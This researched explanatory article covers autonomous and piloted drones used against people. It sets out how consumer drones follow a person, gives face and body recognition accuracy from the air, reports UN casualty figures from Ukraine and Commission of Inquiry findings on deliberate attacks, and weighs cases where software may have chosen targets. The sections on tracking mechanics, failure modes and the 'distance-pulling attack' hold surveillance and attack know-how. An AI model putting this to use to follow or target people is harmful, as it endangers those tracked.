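# Autonomous Drones Used Against People: Strikes, Collisions, Capture, Surveillance and Defences

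## What counts as misuse of an autonomous drone against a person?

A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board. The term includes missile-carrying military aircraft such as the American Predator and Reaper, but the drones that now worry police forces and city officials are much smaller. Most are quadcopters, which take off vertically on four rotors, hover and send live video to the operator. According to *Preparing for Hostile Drones in Urban Environments* (Townsend-Drake, 2024), a report for the Counter Terrorism Preparedness Network, a reliable drone costs under £100 and takes minutes to learn to fly. Official documents often use "unmanned aircraft system" instead, which includes the controller, operator and communication link as well as the aircraft. The UN and the International Civil Aviation Organization prefer that term, while the European Commission chose "drone" in October 2023.

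Soldiers in Ukraine mostly fly FPV (first-person-view) drones, which pilots steer by watching video from the drone's camera. Users can equip the same airframe for surveillance, radio relay or attack, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year.

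Misuse of an autonomous drone against a person means flying one to injure, confine, follow or watch somebody without lawful grounds. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy soldiers but forbids them to attack civilians, so a deliberate strike on a bus queue is misuse in the legal sense, while a strike on a manned trench is not. Both strikes are still evidence of what these drones can do to people.

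"Autonomous" is the harder word to define. Ukrainian weapons makers often use it interchangeably with "AI", according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, and Kate Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the newspaper she suspects marketing drives much of the talk. It helps to ask which decisions a human still makes.

### Four levels of automation

At the simplest level a person flies the drone by hand the whole way, as a soldier does when steering an FPV drone into a truck, or a teenager when hovering one over a neighbour's garden. The flight then depends on the pilot and the radio link. Exhaustion, fear, poor training or a jammed signal can send such a drone uselessly into the countryside (Breaking Defense, 2025, reporting on Bondar's research). Of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, Bondar could confirm AI guidance in only 10,000, about 0.5 per cent. The share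 has certainly risen since.

Many consumer drones can also follow a chosen person, a function that engineers call autonomous target tracking. A cyclist, for example, can mark herself on the controller's screen, and the drone will trail her down a hill at a distance without anyone steering. The software finds her again in each new video frame. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a security study from the University of California, Irvine, gives 20 metres or less as the usual range for following people with consumer models, and notes that US police departments already track individuals this way. The drone follows whomever the operator selects, whether or not that person has agreed to it.

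Terminal guidance is automatic steering in the last part of an attack. The pilot selects an object on the video screen, such as a bunker or a soldier, and the drone finishes the flight even if jamming cuts the link. The Kyiv Independent likens the lock to the focus tracking on a decent digital camera. The Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing strike drone, works in much the same way. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the Molniya's software tracks a moving shape that stands out from the background without classifying it as a tank or anything else. The website Trench Art dates the large-scale spread of such guidance to 2025 on Ukrainian FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The pilot still chooses the victim, including when the victim is a civilian.

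An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. The best example so far comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone hit a gas station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think no human made the final choice of target. The drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. The small onboard computer held terrain images for navigation and code for recognising particular kinds of target. The experts think an operator sent the drone towards the gas station, where it picked out something to hit, such as a propane tank. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that experts believe these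 are the first people Russia has killed without a human in the loop.

This is good evidence, though it comes from one side of a war. The New York Times reporters photographed the computers inside two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in their article. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates could also lack an antenna, so the claim that this one chose its target depends heavily on the experts' reading of its code. If the reconstruction is right, the drone aimed at an object and killed the people near it, rather than searching for people to attack.

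The V2U, another Russian drone, may be closer to full autonomy. CSIS describes it as using computer vision to search for vehicles, infrastructure and human activity, and says that the examples Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other link to an operator. CSIS still says only that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and that caution seems right. In the most alarming case it describes, from May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted that June and July still carried mobile-network modems, so an operator could conceivably have been involved in the May attack.

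The distinction between terminal guidance and an autonomous weapon matters mainly because it affects who judges whether the target is a civilian. Software on Ukrainian drones can tell a tank from a human, Bondar told the Kyiv Independent, but nobody has solved the problem of distinguishing a soldier from a civilian. With terminal guidance, a pilot can still make that judgement, well or badly, but an autonomous weapon has no pilot to make it. The distinction also matters in diplomacy. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to open a path towards an international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, with the United States and Russia among the reluctant countries.

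Before the Zaporizhzhia strike, the Kyiv Independent reported that full autonomy was well out of reach and likely to stay there. The strike has made that forecast outdated, but the article's distinction between one-off demonstrations and mass deployment still holds. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone companies, thought the first was already feasible and the second was a different challenge. Meduza likewise reports that armies have so far used machine vision at scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target.

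### Four kinds of harm

The most serious misuse is an armed strike, in which the drone drops an explosive or carries one into its target. Islamic State used shop-bought quadcopters this way in Syria and Iraq. In *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief from Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil (2026) treat its drone programme as the template that domestic extremists have since tried to copy. In 2022 an explosive drone hit worshippers at a church in Hama, Syria, killing two people and injuring more than a dozen. Townsend-Drake believes the jihadist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham was responsible. In Ukraine, UN monitors have a separate category, "short-range drones", for the small drones used in such strikes near the front line.

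A drone can injure a person without carrying a weapon, because its body and spinning rotors do damage in a collision, whether accidental or deliberate. Drones that follow people are a particular worry because the person's safety depends on the software keeping the drone at a distance. Xie and colleagues showed, in tests on three commercial models, that they could draw a following drone close enough to catch it or make it crash.

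Physical capture or restraint means using a drone to net, trap, lift or hold a person. In the technical literature, "capture" nearly always means catching the drone, as when Xie and colleagues describe a net gun. There is much less evidence about catching people. Paterson and Khalil mention that Lashkar-e-Taiba, an Islamist group based in Pakistan, has tested drones for carrying people, but the aim was to move its own fighters, not to hold captives.

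Surveillance or pursuit causes no physical injury, and it may well be the most common of the four kinds of misuse. It includes filming someone at home, following a former partner to a new address, or hovering over a person who is trying to get away. It can also help someone prepare a more harmful act. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 used a drone to survey them beforehand, and the man behind one of the two attempts to assassinate Donald Trump during the 2024 US presidential campaign also scouted with a drone.

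Harm from piloted drones is far better documented than harm from autonomous ones. A piloted attack can leave a suspect, a seized controller, a video feed or a propaganda film. An autonomous attack has to be inferred from the wreckage, as it was in Zaporizhzhia. It is even harder to establish that software was following someone, because the person being followed cannot tell whether a pilot or a program is steering the drone. Many reports of drone stalking could therefore involve either.

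Any claim about drones harming people should state how automated the drones were. Casualties from hand-flown FPV drones are not evidence that tracking software is dangerous, and a laboratory demonstration of tracking doesn't show how often it has harmed anyone. "Drones are hunting civilians" could mean that a pilot is choosing victims on a screen or that a machine is choosing them on its own. The remedies differ, because jamming the radio link may stop a piloted drone but have no effect on an autonomous one.

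### Who turns drones on people

Armies are using or testing all four levels. Russia and Ukraine began with off-the-shelf drones and quickly started building their own. Ukraine has been testing target-selecting systems in Russian-annexed Crimea, with no reported deaths as of August 2026.

Armed groups were using small drones as early as 2004, when the Lebanese movement Hezbollah flew Iranian-made ones over Israel for surveillance. Hamas used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, targeting civilians and first responders as well as soldiers.

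Outside war, terrorists and extremists have plotted more drone attacks than they have carried out successfully. In 2018, assassins flew two explosive drones at Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but failed to kill him. Townsend-Drake described the domestic terrorist threat from drones as relatively low in 2024, and two years later Paterson and Khalil reported a sharp rise in violent plots over five years. Both can be true, since a low threat can rise steeply and still be fairly low. Paterson and Khalil do not expect domestic extremists to match battlefield equipment, and they note that building autonomous navigation takes coding skill and testing beyond most plotters. Ready-made assistance, however, comes with the drone and lowers the skill a pilot needs.

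Criminals mostly use drones against property. Smugglers fly contraband into prisons and across borders, and French police arrested two men who reportedly used a drone to get into a bank and take about 134,000 euros. Drug cartels look like an exception, and extremists with military backgrounds discuss cartel drones online alongside Ukrainian ones as innovations to learn from.

Stalking takes fewer people and less equipment than any of these. One person with a shop-bought camera drone can frighten a victim for months. Xie and colleagues list stalking first among the criminal uses of the function that lets a drone follow someone.

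Police forces and security firms can also misuse drones. Following a suspect by drone can be lawful policing, but it becomes misuse when officers have no legal authority for the flight, when they continue it long after its purpose has ended, or when a private guard pursues someone he has no right to pursue. Xie and colleagues class law enforcement as a benign use of tracking, which is fair as a default, but a police drone uses the same tracking function as a stalker's drone. The difference lies in the authority for the flight and the limits on it, neither of which a bystander can see from the ground.

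### Counter-drone tools matter twice

A counter-drone system detects drones, stops them, or both. Officials call stopping a drone "mitigation", which covers jamming it, taking over its radio link, catching it and destroying it. These tools protect people under threat, but imperfectly. Paterson and Khalil warn of collateral damage when a drone comes down in a populated area.

Some of the tools are themselves interceptor drones, which track another drone in flight and steer into it, or close enough to net it. Ukraine needs them against the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia sends deep into the country. In the Kyiv Independent's report on them, Azhnyuk said that most Ukrainian interceptors still lacked AI and relied on a pilot watching video. Terminal guidance has since reached them. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR* reports that dozens of companies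 are working on it, according to Brave1, the Ukrainian state's defence-technology cluster, which has made it a priority for 2026.

All of these examples involve drones chasing drones, and being able to hit an aircraft does not make an interceptor a weapon for hunting people. But defence spending pays for better tracking, better steering in the last seconds of a chase, and flying nets, and some of this technology will be available to people who want to catch a person instead of a drone.

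Deceiving a drone's software can also protect people or help criminals. Xie and colleagues study a "distance-pulling attack", which makes a tracking drone register its target as moving away, so that it flies closer. They acknowledge that the "attacker" may be someone protecting her privacy and safety, who wants to bring a stalker's drone within reach and find out who is flying it. A smuggler could use the same attack on a border patrol drone.

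## How does a drone follow a person on its own, and when does it fail?

A drone follows a person by drawing a rectangle around their figure in its video image and redrawing it many times a second. The software doesn't need the person's name, and on most products it doesn't need their face either. The rectangle is usually enough to keep up with someone, but relying on so little information explains most of the ways following fails and why people can deceive the drone.

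### From a tap on the screen to a moving aircraft

The user first marks the person on the controller's screen. On the Mini 4 Pro, a camera drone from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, she either drags a box around the person or taps one of the people or vehicles the app highlights (DJI, 2023). The camera then stays pointed at the person, but the user still flies the drone until she switches to a mode called ActiveTrack and taps "GO". She can have the drone trail behind, lead from the front or fly alongside at up to 12 metres per second, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. The newer Mini 5 Pro also adapts to what the person is doing. In DroneXL's *DJI Mini 5 Pro Focus Track User Guide (POI, Spotlight and ActiveTrack)* (2025), a bicycle icon appears when the reviewer rides off on a bike, and the drone adjusts its flying.

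Software called a single-object tracker uses the image inside the user's box as a template and compares it with each new video frame. For each frame, it proposes several boxes, each with a position, width, height and confidence score, and selects the one with the highest score. According to Xie and colleagues, drones normally act on the selected box only if its score is high enough for safe flight.

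An outer control loop then uses the box to steer the drone. If the box drifts towards the edge of the picture, the drone turns, moves sideways or climbs until the box is central again. If the box shrinks or grows, the drone moves forward or back. Xie and colleagues explain in their conference slides that a centred person can move suddenly without leaving the picture, and that a steady distance lowers the risk of a collision while keeping the person large enough to track. *Real-Time Visual Intelligence on Low-Cost UAVs* (2026) describes a follow function for the DJI Tello, a very small and cheap drone, that uses a standard method called PID control. The strength of each correction depends on how large the error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing, which helps the drone settle into position without overshooting. The Tello followed only while the software kept finding a face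 over several consecutive frames.

The outer loop controls the motors indirectly, by sending commands such as "forward" to the flight controller. There, a much faster inner loop adjusts the rotors to keep the aircraft level and steady in the wind. The inner loop does the same job whether the commands come from a tracker or a human pilot.

Each movement changes the next picture, which determines the next command, so a mistake in one frame can carry over into later frames.

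### Why the drone measures a box

An ordinary camera doesn't measure depth. Some drones also carry range sensors, but these don't reach far. DJI lists a range of 8 m for the forward-facing laser sensor on its Neo 2, and the Tello has no depth sensor. Most following drones therefore judge distance from the size of the box around the person in the image.

A person's height in pixels equals the camera's focal length (in pixels) multiplied by the person's real height and divided by their distance from the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall appears 170 pixels tall at 10 m and 85 pixels tall at 20 m. If the user starts the follow function at 10 m, the drone tries to keep the box around the person 170 pixels tall. When the person walks away to 20 m, the box shrinks to 85 pixels, and the drone flies forward until the box measures 170 pixels again, which puts it back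 at 10 m.

The drone can do this without knowing the person's height or the camera's focal length. Neither changes during the flight, so both cancel out, and a box half as tall means the person is twice as far away, whether they are an adult or a child. The estimate gets less precise with distance. In this example, a one-pixel error shifts the estimate by about 6 cm at 10 m and about 24 cm at 20 m.

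*A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (2026) tested the relationship on a real drone that obeys hand gestures only after recognising its operator's face. The study measured the face box at marked distances and calculated that the drone's setting would hold it 0.94 m from the operator. The box shrank as expected out to 1.75 m, but then grew from 132 pixels to more than 200 at 2.5 m. A face should look smaller as it gets further away, so the software must have been boxing something else.

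Size is also a poor guide to distance when the person changes shape. If the person in the example crouches to 1.2 m, the box shrinks to 120 pixels, the same as for a standing person 14 m away, and a drone that relied on size alone would move in to about 7 m from them. DJI tells users to be extra vigilant when the subject changes shape drastically. Xie and colleagues exploited the same weakness with a printed umbrella.

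### Where following breaks down

The Mini 4 Pro can follow a person from a horizontal distance of 4 to 20 m, though DJI recommends staying within 15 m. The Mini 5 Pro has the same 20 m limit, but its maximum height is 50 m instead of 20 m (DJI, 2025), so it can be nearly 54 m from the person in a straight line and still be within its supported range. The Mini 4 Pro can follow vehicles and boats, which fill more of the picture, from up to 100 m away. The 20 m limit is best read as the distance within which manufacturers expect following to work well, since the tracking method itself has no fixed cut-off.

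If something blocks the camera's view of the person, the Mini 4 Pro keeps flying at the same speed and in the same direction for eight seconds while its software searches. In that time, a drone following a walker covers about 12 m, and one at top speed covers 96 m. If it hasn't found the person after ten seconds, it leaves ActiveTrack. The user can resume the pursuit by marking the person again.

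A drone can also keep following the wrong target after confusing it with the right one. DJI warns that the tracker may swap one subject for another when they pass close together, and advises caution when the subject's colour or pattern resembles the background. When DroneXL (2025) tested the Mini 5 Pro on a car moving at about 15 metres per second, the drone sometimes switched to another car of similar colour, and the reviewer had to reset it by hand. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in FarSight, a more elaborate system for recognising people from far away. The team's first choice of tracking software mixed up people who had crossed in front of one another, until they added a step that compares each figure with stored image patches.

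In both manuals, DJI also urges extra care in light below 300 lux, roughly the level in an office, and above 10,000 lux, which a sunny afternoon easily exceeds. The drone doesn't stop working at either figure. But on the Mini 4 Pro, ActiveTrack is unavailable when the light is too poor for the vision sensors, and the whole tracking feature is unavailable in night video mode.

The most important limit for bystanders is that a DJI drone following somebody cannot avoid moving people, animals or vehicles, according to both manuals. DJI also warns against using the function near thin branches, power lines, glass or plain white walls, and DroneXL's reviewer had to step in when branches confused the Mini 5 Pro. The Neo 2 can follow at 12 metres per second, but DJI rates its forward obstacle sensing only up to 8, so its sensors cannot reliably protect anybody at full speed. DJI advises users not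 to track children.

Battery life limits how long a drone can follow someone. The Neo 2 flies for about 19 minutes, or 17 with its propeller guards fitted. DJI lists 36 minutes for the Mini 5 Pro, or 52 with a larger battery. The company measured these times in laboratory conditions, and real flights are usually shorter. A drone therefore can't follow somebody all day on one battery, but this limit offers little protection against an operator who comes back every evening.

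### Finding a named person is a different task

A drone starts following a person who is already in view. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 150 papers, separates three tasks that people often confuse. Detection means finding any people in an image and where they are. Re-identification means deciding whether images from different cameras or different times show the same person. Identification means naming the person by comparing the image with images of known people.

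Detection needs the least detail and works from the greatest height. The American Gorgon Stare system, which the survey traces to 2011, put 368 cameras on a large military drone and could watch a city 10 km across from an altitude of 7 km. Each pixel covered 15 cm of ground, so a pedestrian filled only a few pixels, enough to follow them but far too few to recognise them. Aerial images also make detection harder. When researchers switched two well-known detection programs from ground-level to aerial photographs, performance fell by 50 per cent for one and 30 per cent for the other.

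A stalker recognises his victim himself and marks her on the screen, so weak face recognition protects her very little. That weakness matters far more when somebody wants software to search for one person without a human watching the video.

#### Faces

With the camera from the earlier example, a head 24 cm high covers 24 pixels at 10 m and 12 pixels at 20 m. Liu and colleagues count a face as visible only when the head is at least 20 pixels high, so beyond 12 m this camera would lose a usable face while still showing the body clearly. A longer lens extends that distance, but the drone's height adds a second problem, because the camera looks down on foreheads and hair.

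Face recognition works well at close range but gets much worse from a few metres up. The software in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* had an error rate of 0.32 per cent on a benchmark, at the setting where it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected people equally often, though the drone operated only about a metre from its operator. In *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers* (2026), software named the right person in 69.9 per cent of angled images taken from a height of 3 m, 50.6 per cent from 4 m and 40.5 per cent from 5 m. Reconstructing the faces with a neural network before matching them improved accuracy by up to 82 per cent in relative terms.

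Those images come from the DroneFace dataset, which, according to *BirdsEye-RU* (2026), shows 11 people standing still with neutral expressions, photographed from 2 to 17 m away by a camera on a stick. A vibrating drone filming people who turn their heads would probably do worse. *GaitFace* (2026) tested four leading face-recognition models on people 100 m from a ground-level camera and judged standard designs "practically ineffective", even though one of the four had missed fewer than 1 per cent of matches between good photographs.

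#### Bodies and clothes

Re-identification can work without a face, using clothing, build and the way a person walks. It is usually scored by how often the software's first guess is right. *AG-VPReID* (2025) matches drone video to footage from ground cameras, and the full dataset covers 6,630 people, according to *Seeing Across Time and Views* (2025). *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) also does this, at lower altitudes. *VReID-XFD* (2026) has the hardest conditions, in a competition that Hambarde, Proença and colleagues organised for ten teams. The footage shows 371 people on seven university campuses in Portugal, Turkey, Angola and India, filmed by a drone up to 120 m high and up to 120 m away. Each person wore different outfits in the two outdoor sessions.

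| Study | Drone's height | First guess right |
|---|---|---|
| *AG-VPReID* | 15 m | 80.7% |
| | 30 m | 79.0% |
| | 80 m | 67.6% |
| | 120 m | 53.0% |
| *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* | 10 m | 36.0% |
| | 15 m | 15.9% |
| Hambarde and colleagues | 5.8–120 m | 37.8% (best team) |

Accuracy fell with height in every study that varied it, but scores at the same height differ widely between tests. At 15 m, scores were 80.7 per cent in one test and 15.9 per cent in another, so the results don't support a single distance at which drones can recognise people. The scores depend on the software, the cameras and the people in the dataset. Clothing accounts for some of the variation. In *AG-VPReID*, a change of clothes lowered the first-guess score for drone footage from 71.9 to 65.8 per cent.

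Hambarde and colleagues also found that views from directly overhead were harder than slanted ones, and that height hurt performance more than angle did. They expected close to random results for a large collection of people when great height, an overhead view and long distance were combined.

Recognising a person is also harder in the dark, because the drone may film in infrared while the reference pictures are in colour. In *AG-VPReID.VIR* (2025), the software's first guess was right 33.9 per cent of the time when it searched infrared footage for a person seen in colour, and 21.8 per cent of the time when it searched colour footage for a person seen in infrared.

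#### Searching a list

The strongest results come from combining face, gait and body shape, as FarSight does. Liu and colleagues tested FarSight on data from BRIAR, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. BRIAR is meant to support missions including counterterrorism and border security (IARPA, 2025). The data include video from up to 1,000 m away and from drones as high as 400 m, mixed with footage from ground-level cameras, so the results do not reflect drone footage alone.

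FarSight is much less accurate when the person filmed may not be on its list, or when their face is not usable. For 424 people filmed from long range or from above with their faces visible, it placed the right person among its top 20 candidates 95.5 per cent of the time. In that test, everyone filmed was certain to be on the list, which is not guaranteed in a real search. When the researchers allowed for strangers, and set the system so that only 1 per cent of them would trigger a false match, it missed 44.9 per cent of the people who were on the list. With no usable face, it missed 69.3 per cent.

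The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran its own comparison in 2025, giving each system one frontal photograph per person. FarSight missed 32 per cent of matches, while two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 per cent. If FarSight performed at that level while searching 1,000 strangers for one listed person, it would wrongly flag about ten of the strangers and have roughly a two-in-three chance of flagging the right person. A police officer could check the alerts by eye, but a machine that acted on every alert would be wrong most of the time.

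These figures are improving fast. On the same test of people with visible faces, an earlier version of FarSight, presented in 2024, missed 79.2 per cent. The 2025 version processed seven frames of high-definition video a second on a workstation graphics card. That is far more hardware than a palm-sized drone carries, so a drone that small would have to send its video to a computer on the ground.

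## What do small drones do to people in war, and how autonomous are they?

The small drones that kill civilians in Ukraine rarely need software that can pick a named person out of a crowd, which remains hard to do. Usually, a pilot watching live video sees someone cycling to work or waiting for a bus and decides to attack. Very few reports describe software making the final choice of target, and the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence that pilots have chosen to attack civilians.

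### Civilian casualties in Ukraine

The best record of what small drones do to people in war comes from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), whose Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counts casualties from short-range drones separately from those caused by Russia's missiles and long-range attack drones. *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025), a UN News story reprinted by Global Issues, reports that the mission verified 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 civilian injuries from short-range drones between the start of the full-scale invasion in February 2022 and April 2025. Casualties rose steadily in late 2023 and early 2024, jumped in July 2024 and reached a record in April 2025.

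Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed at least 111 civilians and injured 710 in July 2026, the worst month since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Over the 38 months to April 2025, they had killed an average of about ten civilians a month.

The table compares July with three other months of 2026. June's figures come from OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2026* (2026), September's from EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026), and October's from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026).

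| Month in 2026 | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones | Share of all civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 89 | 588 | 30% |
| July | 111 | 710 | 27% |
| September | 87 | 475 | 23% |
| October | 68 | 380 | 19% |

In these four months, short-range drones killed 355 civilians and injured 2,153, almost as many as in the first three years and two months of the full-scale war.

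Casualties from short-range drones dropped by 45 per cent between July and October, while casualties from all weapons dropped by 23 per cent. The decline may not last. The monitoring mission thinks a temporary ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from the city of Kherson, may partly explain why Kherson region suffered less in October than in earlier months. During that ceasefire, the mission recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region, though mines continued to injure people.

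Short-range drones are not the main cause of civilian casualties in Ukraine as a whole. In October, missiles and long-range drones caused 55 per cent of civilian casualties, killing 177 people and injuring 1,108, while glide bombs killed 92 and injured 331. A single bombing can also kill far more people than a small drone could. On 2 November 2026, bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha where civilians had gathered to collect aid, and two weeks later Ukrainian authorities put the death toll at 72, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026).

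Near the front line, though, short-range drones cause most of the deaths and injuries, a few people at a time. Frontliner explains that a pilot can steer towards one moving car and correct the course in flight, and that a nationwide air-raid alert gives no useful warning of such an attack. People who want to leave and ambulances coming for the wounded have to cross the same territory. Danielle Bell, who heads the monitoring mission, said that displaced civilians describe feeling hunted while they shop for food or walk their dogs (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026)).

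### How the monitors count, and whom they miss

The monitoring mission counts a casualty only when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the case is genuine, a lower standard than proof in a criminal court but a much higher one than a report on social media. Its totals are therefore minimums, and they grow as it finishes checking older cases. For the first half of 2025 it first reported 6,754 civilians killed or injured, according to UN News (2025). A year later its figure for the same six months was 6,856. An increase of only 1.5 per cent suggests that a new monthly figure is a decent guide, at least for the areas the monitors can reach.

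Up to April 2025, Russian attacks on Ukrainian-controlled territory caused 89 per cent of the casualties from short-range drones. The other 11 per cent, roughly 330 people, were in Russian-occupied territory, where drones struck public transport and clearly marked ambulances. Ukrainian forces were most likely responsible for those attacks. Bell, speaking of short-range drones in general, said nobody could call their use compliant with the laws of war.

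The occupied areas also have the weakest count. For October 2026 the mission verified 12 civilians killed and 18 injured there by weapons of all kinds, while Russian authorities, in public statements about individual incidents, reported at least 90 killed and 306 injured. Russian exaggeration, the mission's lack of access, or both could explain the gap, and the mission says it could not verify the vast majority of the allegations. It also warns that public information from these areas is becoming scarcer and that the true toll could be significantly higher than its confirmed figures. The fall in verified cases there between 2025 and the first half of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that fewer people are being hurt.

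Figures for Russia itself have the same problem. Russian authorities reported 250 civilians killed and 1,596 injured in Russia in the first half of 2026, up 121 per cent on a year earlier, according to UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026). These totals are large enough to take seriously, but the mission has not been able to check most of the incidents. The totals also cover every kind of weapon, so they don't show how many people short-range drones have killed or injured there.

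### Were the attacks in Kherson deliberate?

High casualties could come from careless pilots, poor cameras or soldiers hiding among civilians. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine looked into this along the Ukrainian-held bank of the Dnipro, opposite the Russian positions, for its May 2025 paper, *They are hunting us*. The Human Rights Council set up the commission in March 2022 to investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. The commission found attacks on civilians in the city of Kherson and 16 other places along more than 100 km of river.

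The investigators interviewed 91 people, examined more than 300 published videos of attacks and worked out the exact location of 124 of them. They also identified and interviewed people who appeared in the videos. One was a 33-year-old man who noticed a drone following him down a street in Kherson in January 2025. He hid under a tree, the drone stopped above him, and he jumped aside just before it dropped an explosive that injured his leg in five places. A Russian Telegram channel posted the video.

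Other victims included a woman of 61 who was boarding a minibus and a man of 60 who was driving through a village to hand out humanitarian aid. Many victims were older people who could not move fast enough to escape. Ukrainian prosecutors told the commission's investigators that 146 civilians had been killed and 1,405 injured in two districts of Kherson region between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

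The commission concluded that the pilots meant to hit civilians. The videos came from the drones' own feeds, so they show what the pilots saw. Most of the attacks took place in daylight, and the pilots chased and struck people who were visibly civilians. The investigators found no soldiers or military equipment at those places and times. Telegram channels linked to the military units then posted the footage, set to music, with warnings that any vehicle inside a mapped "red zone" was a target. The commission found that the attacks were war crimes and together amounted to murder as a crime against humanity, and that their main purpose was to spread terror.

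In October 2025 the commission extended these findings in its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine*. It described a campaign along more than 300 km of the river, through three regions, and found another crime against humanity, the forcible transfer of the population. Local authorities counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured there since July 2024, and almost 3,000 homes damaged or destroyed. The pilots had also attacked fire and repair crews, so houses that caught fire often burned down. Thousands of people left. Those who stayed were mainly older residents with nowhere to go and people looking after relatives.

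The evidence that pilots deliberately attacked civilians is about as strong as evidence from a war gets, because the attackers recorded the attacks themselves. The finding that Russia's leadership ran the campaign as state policy relies more on inference. The commission bases it on the fact that pilots used the same method for many months, that this took resources, and that it found no sign the Russian authorities tried to stop them. One of the most active Telegram channels, with about 50,000 subscribers, was registered with the Russian communications regulator. The inference seems reasonable, but no court has tested it, and Russia did not answer 35 written requests from the commission.

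The commission's material also comes from only one side of the river. It could not reach a conclusion on Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas, because it had no access to those areas, feared for the safety of witnesses and got no answers from Moscow. Its findings about Russian pilots still stand, but the lack of similar findings about Ukrainian pilots does not clear Ukrainian pilots of the allegations.

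These were piloted attacks. The commission describes a remote pilot who watches live video, selects a target and releases an explosive, and in October it called the drones "remotely piloted". Most were modified consumer models, many of them recognisably from DJI, which makes the person-following drones described in the previous section. DJI says that its products are not for military use and that it suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. A pilot might have used a follow function to keep somebody in view during a chase, but the pilot, not the software, would still have picked that person and released the explosive.

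### Beyond Ukraine

No other war has a monthly count of drone casualties as detailed as Ukraine's. Faine Greenwood, a researcher who specialises in small drones, has begun to map drone attacks on civilians around the world in a database built from public sources. In *What Can We Do About Drone Attacks on Civilians?* (2026), Greenwood writes that deliberate attacks on civilians with drones have become "exponentially more common" since early 2024. The UN's figures for Ukraine fit that description fairly well. For the rest of the world it remains an expert's judgement, because the database includes only attacks that someone filmed or reported, and it will over-represent combatants who boast about their attacks online.

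Greenwood attributes the spread of small drones in war to shared knowledge. Russian and Ukrainian fighters and hobbyists have spent four years publicly posting videos, technical advice and software code, and veterans of the war have started to lend their skills to other countries and armed groups. Greenwood also warns that advice to civilians goes out of date quickly, and recalls several times since 2022 when a technical change made sound advice dangerous.

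Drones have also killed many people outside Ukraine. In Sudan, a drone strike on a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher killed more than 70 people in September 2025, and local medics blamed the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The following day in Haiti, explosive drones hit Cité Soleil, a poor district of Port-au-Prince, where a gang leader was celebrating his birthday. The Associated Press reported that at least eight children died. The Haitian case more closely resembles Ukraine, because the authorities in Haiti use small explosive drones against gangs in crowded neighbourhoods, whereas both sides in Sudan also fly much larger aircraft. The drones are not known to have chosen their targets autonomously in either attack.

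Greenwood illustrates recent incidents, including an August 2026 attack on a man selling vegetables at a market in Kherson. The weapon was a fibre-optic drone, which its pilot controls through a thin cable that unspools behind it. Such a drone sends no radio signal to its pilot, and jamming cannot cut the link. Anyone relying on radio detectors could easily mistake it for an autonomous drone, but a human steers it all the way.

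### Has software chosen whom to kill?

The claim that drones have killed people autonomously rests mainly on three episodes, in Libya in 2020, near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar in 2024, and in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

#### Libya, 2020

In March 2021 the UN Security Council's Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on the country, published a report that led to headlines about the first killer robots. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down forces allied with the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive into its target. According to the panel, the weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

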